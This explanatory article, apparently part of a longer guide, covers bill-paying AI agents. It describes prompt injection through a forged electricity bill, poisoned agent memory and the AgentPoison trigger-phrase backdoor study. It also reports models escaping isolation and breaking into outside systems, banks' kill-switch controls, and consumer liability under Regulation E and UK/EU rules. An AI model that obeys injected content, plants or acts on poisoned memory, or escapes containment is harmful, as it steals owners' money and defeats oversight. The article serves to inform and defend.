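If 1% of a text filter's alarms are real and an attacker could still take $500, stopping the agent saves an average of $5 per alarm. That hardly justifies a full shutdown that takes up half an hour of the owner's time. Holding payments to new accounts is much less disruptive and prevents most of the same loss, so it suits a weak alarm better. No spending limit caps *S* for the medical record, which is a reason to lock it early.

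### Poisoned memory

Many agents save notes between sessions so that the owner doesn't have to repeat things. After reading the forged bill, the household's agent might save the note "The electricity supplier's account has changed", followed by the attacker's account number. The program clears the context when the session ends. When a genuine bill arrives a month later, the program loads the relevant notes into a new context and the agent pays the attacker again, even though the inbox no longer contains anything malicious.

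Restarting the model or replacing it with a newer one doesn't remove a poisoned note, because the note is in a file or database that the program reads each time. Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is unreliable, because it has to read the poisoned notes to do so, and a note about a new bank account looks routine.

In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues tested how few malicious examples an attacker needs to plant in an agent's memory. They attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that works with health records. Each agent looks up stored examples similar to its current request and uses them to decide what to do. They added a few malicious examples and used an optimisation method to find a short trigger phrase. When a request contained the phrase, the agent's search was very likely to return the malicious examples.

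The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although less than 0.1% of the stored entries were malicious. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1%, so an owner watching the agent's ordinary work would have noticed nothing. Spot checks wouldn't have helped much either, because if one entry in 1,000 is malicious, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

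Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write to the memory and get the trigger phrase into a request. Those are strong assumptions for a thief who sends forged bills, and the models they used are now old. But the household's attacker doesn't need either ability, because the agent itself writes the note, as in the ChatGPT flaw mentioned at the start, and any request to pay for electricity will retrieve it.

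### Restoring a clean memory

The simplest repair is to restore a dated snapshot, a copy of the agent's memory that the agent can't change. Suppose the program saves one every Sunday, the forged bill arrived on Wednesday 7 October, and the owner noticed on 28 October. The owner can restore the snapshot of 4 October, but loses everything the agent has learned since then, perhaps including a real change of address. The owner also has to know when the attack began. If an earlier forged bill had arrived in September, the snapshot of 4 October would already be poisoned.

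The program can repair the agent's memory more precisely if it records when the agent wrote each note and which email, web page or request the note came from. Once the owner has identified the forged bill, the program can delete every note that came from it, along with later notes based on those, and keep the rest. Even before anyone notices an attack, a firewall can use these records to block an account number from a note that came from an email. That account number could get through if the developer treated all saved notes as trusted.

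This gets harder when the agent condenses its notes. If one of 50 summarized notes came from the forged bill, the program has to discard the whole summary or, if it kept the original notes, rebuild it from the other 49. An owner can combine the two methods by restoring an old snapshot and then adding later notes that came directly from the owner.

Neither method repairs anything outside the agent. If the agent added a payee at the bank or deleted an allergy from a medical record, the bank or hospital has to undo the change using its own records.

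### How banks are restricting their own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several US banks then set up internal teams to check their own systems for similar weaknesses, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026). The article is about agents that banks run for tasks such as processing loans, not the customers' agents that banks have been blocking.

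The report relies on unnamed sources, and the number of sources for each claim varies. The table also uses the longer text in Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*.

| Measure | Sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four |
| Reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent and identify processes it created | Four |
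| Studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's login | Four |
| Giving agents fewer credentials and permissions | Two |
| Keeping passwords and records beyond agents' reach | One |
| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Testing backup processes for when an agent has to stop | One |

Three sources said that some of the access controls already existed and that banks had since tested, reinforced or extended them. One said the July incident showed that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions.

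The banks' measures closely match the household's response. Banks keep activity records where the agent can't alter them, and they look for processes that would keep running after the agent is stopped. The backup processes cover loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, where a sudden stop would itself do damage. A bank without a backup for these tasks may hesitate to use its kill switch.

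It is unclear how far the banks have progressed. Hindustan Times says no bank has been affected by such an incident, so these controls have not been tested in a real one. "Reviewing" a kill switch may mean that a bank has one or that it is deciding whether to build one. A survey described in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* suggests that many banks lacked kill switches, though it concerned AI models in general. The Daily Record (2026) reports that US bank supervisors were already asking about human oversight and kill switches in June.

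### How far each kind of loss can be undone

An owner can recover money if the payment is reversed, which takes the money back from the recipient, or if the bank reimburses the owner and bears the loss itself. Instant transfers usually cannot be reversed, but the bank may still owe the owner a refund if the payment was unauthorised.

| What the agent sent | Chance of reversal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
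| Credit card payment | Good | US customers generally have 60 days from the statement to dispute it |
| Bank debit, where the payee collects the money | Good | US customers should report it within 60 days of the statement; in the EU, customers can usually reclaim a direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason |
| Instant transfer | Poor | The money arrives within seconds, and the recipient's bank can usually only ask for it back |
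| Wire transfer | Poor once the recipient's bank has accepted it | The customer may be bound even by an unauthorised order |
| Cryptocurrency | Almost none | The issuers of some coins can freeze them if the owner reports the theft in time |
| Medical data | None | The owner can only try to prevent further disclosure |

The American 60-day limit for credit cards comes from American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready*. Credit cards also let the owner dispute a purchase the agent had authority to make, if the goods didn't arrive as agreed or the owner didn't accept them, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). In practice the merchant bears that loss.

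At the other extreme, wires fall under state commercial law, Goodwin explains. If a bank and its customer agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even if the wire was unauthorised. However, in a 2025 case against Citibank, a federal judge in New York took a view more favourable to consumers who order wires online. An agent that pays household bills has little need to send wires, so the simplest protection is to ask the bank to disable them.

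### Whether US customers have a claim

Press reports in November 2026 gave the impression that US customers who give an agent their login have no claim if it loses their money. JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Ally Bank have warned customers about such losses, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). Wells Fargo's new terms, covered in PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026), took effect on 24 November. They treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Similar terms at Chase take effect in January 2027.

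A federal rule called Regulation E covers most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the rule, says in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that no agreement can take away the rights the rule gives, and that a bank can't make customers pay more because they were careless. A bank's terms therefore matter only where Regulation E already leaves the loss with the customer.

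CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority, and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", which can be a card, a code or a login, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

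The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, applies the exclusion when a consumer lets a relative or co-worker make transfers and that person exceeds their authority. The consumer is then fully liable, which is the strongest support for the banks. In the consumer's favour, the commentary counts a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery.

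The table applies these rules to agents.

| What happened | Probable result under Regulation E | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| A thief hacks the agent's provider, copies the login and uses it | Unauthorised | The CFPB gives almost this example |
| A fake agent service tricks the owner into handing over the login | Unauthorised | The CFPB says the owner hasn't "furnished" the login |
| A genuine agent misunderstands the owner and pays too much | The owner bears the loss | Likely, by analogy with the relative or co-worker |
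| The agent pays after the owner has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | Unauthorised | Likely, for the same reason |
| An attacker hijacks a genuine agent through a forged bill | Unclear | Open |

The law is uncertain partly because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A court might treat the agent's provider as the person who received the login, in which case the exclusion applies. It might instead treat the agent as the owner's tool, like a web browser, and conclude that the owner started the payment. Either reading favours the bank when an agent makes an honest mistake.

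A hijacking is harder to classify because it also involves an attacker, who never had any authority. The CFPB considers a transfer unauthorised when a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and uses the payment app on it. An owner could argue that hijacking an agent is much the same. The bank could reply that the attacker never held the login, and that the agent, which did, exceeded its authority.

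The owner's argument seems stronger when an injection makes the agent send 500 to a second account that nobody asked it to pay. It is weaker for the forged electricity bill, because the owner asked for that payment, and an owner who had read the same bill and paid it personally would normally have no claim for an unauthorised transfer.

Lawyers disagree about how open the question is. Goodwin considers the position between customer and bank "largely settled" in the bank's favour, but doesn't discuss prompt injection. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, thinks agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E. The Consumer Bankers Association says existing rules have an "uncertain application" to agents' payments. Lawyers expect the courts to have to deal with the question, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

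Regulators have said little about AI agents. Chargeflow, which sells software for payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on them as of November 2026. It reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in nonbinding remarks in September that this was not the time for new laws on agents, and that companies shouldn't use agents to shield themselves from blame.

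### What a prompt report is worth

If a transfer counts as unauthorised, the owner's share of the loss depends on how soon they report it. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits that share to $50 if the owner tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen the card or login. After that the limit is $500. An owner who hasn't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sent the statement can lose everything taken from then until the report, if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented it.

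In an example from *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), a thief with a stolen debit card takes $100, then $600 and, months later, $400. The customer knew about the theft from the first day but reported it only after the last payment, so the customer is liable for $900 of the $1,100. Reporting it within two business days would have limited the loss to $50.

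The owner should therefore tell the bank that the agent's transfers are no longer authorised, as well as disconnecting the agent in its own app. If the agent's provider counts as the person who received the login, this notice ends the exclusion for later transfers. The owner may give notice by phone, in person or in writing, and should keep a record of it.

The owner may also have a claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin regards this as the real unsettled question, to be decided case by case from what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. A bank can't supply most of that evidence. It may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A signed mandate or an independent log would provide the missing evidence, although either could also show that the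 agent did what the owner asked.

### The UK and the European Union

Banks in the UK and the EU generally have to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. When a thief uses a lost or stolen card or login, the customer can lose at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Neither the UK nor the EU has settled whether giving a password to an unapproved agent counts as gross negligence.

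The UK also protects many people who were tricked into making a payment themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims up to £85,000 if the money went by domestic bank transfer. They can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. These rules would probably cover an owner who paid the forged electricity bill themselves, which US law normally wouldn't. But the rules are written for cases where the fraudster deceived the customer, and it is unclear whether deceiving the customer's agent is enough.

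EU law gives less protection to customers who approve a fraudulent payment, but since October 2025 banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before they send a transfer. The forged bill would probably fail this check, because the account doesn't belong to the electricity company. The bank may have to refund the payment if it fails to give a required warning, but a payer who goes ahead despite a warning normally bears the loss. With an agent, the warning may appear on a screen that the owner never sees, and it isn't yet clear in law whether that counts as warning the owner.
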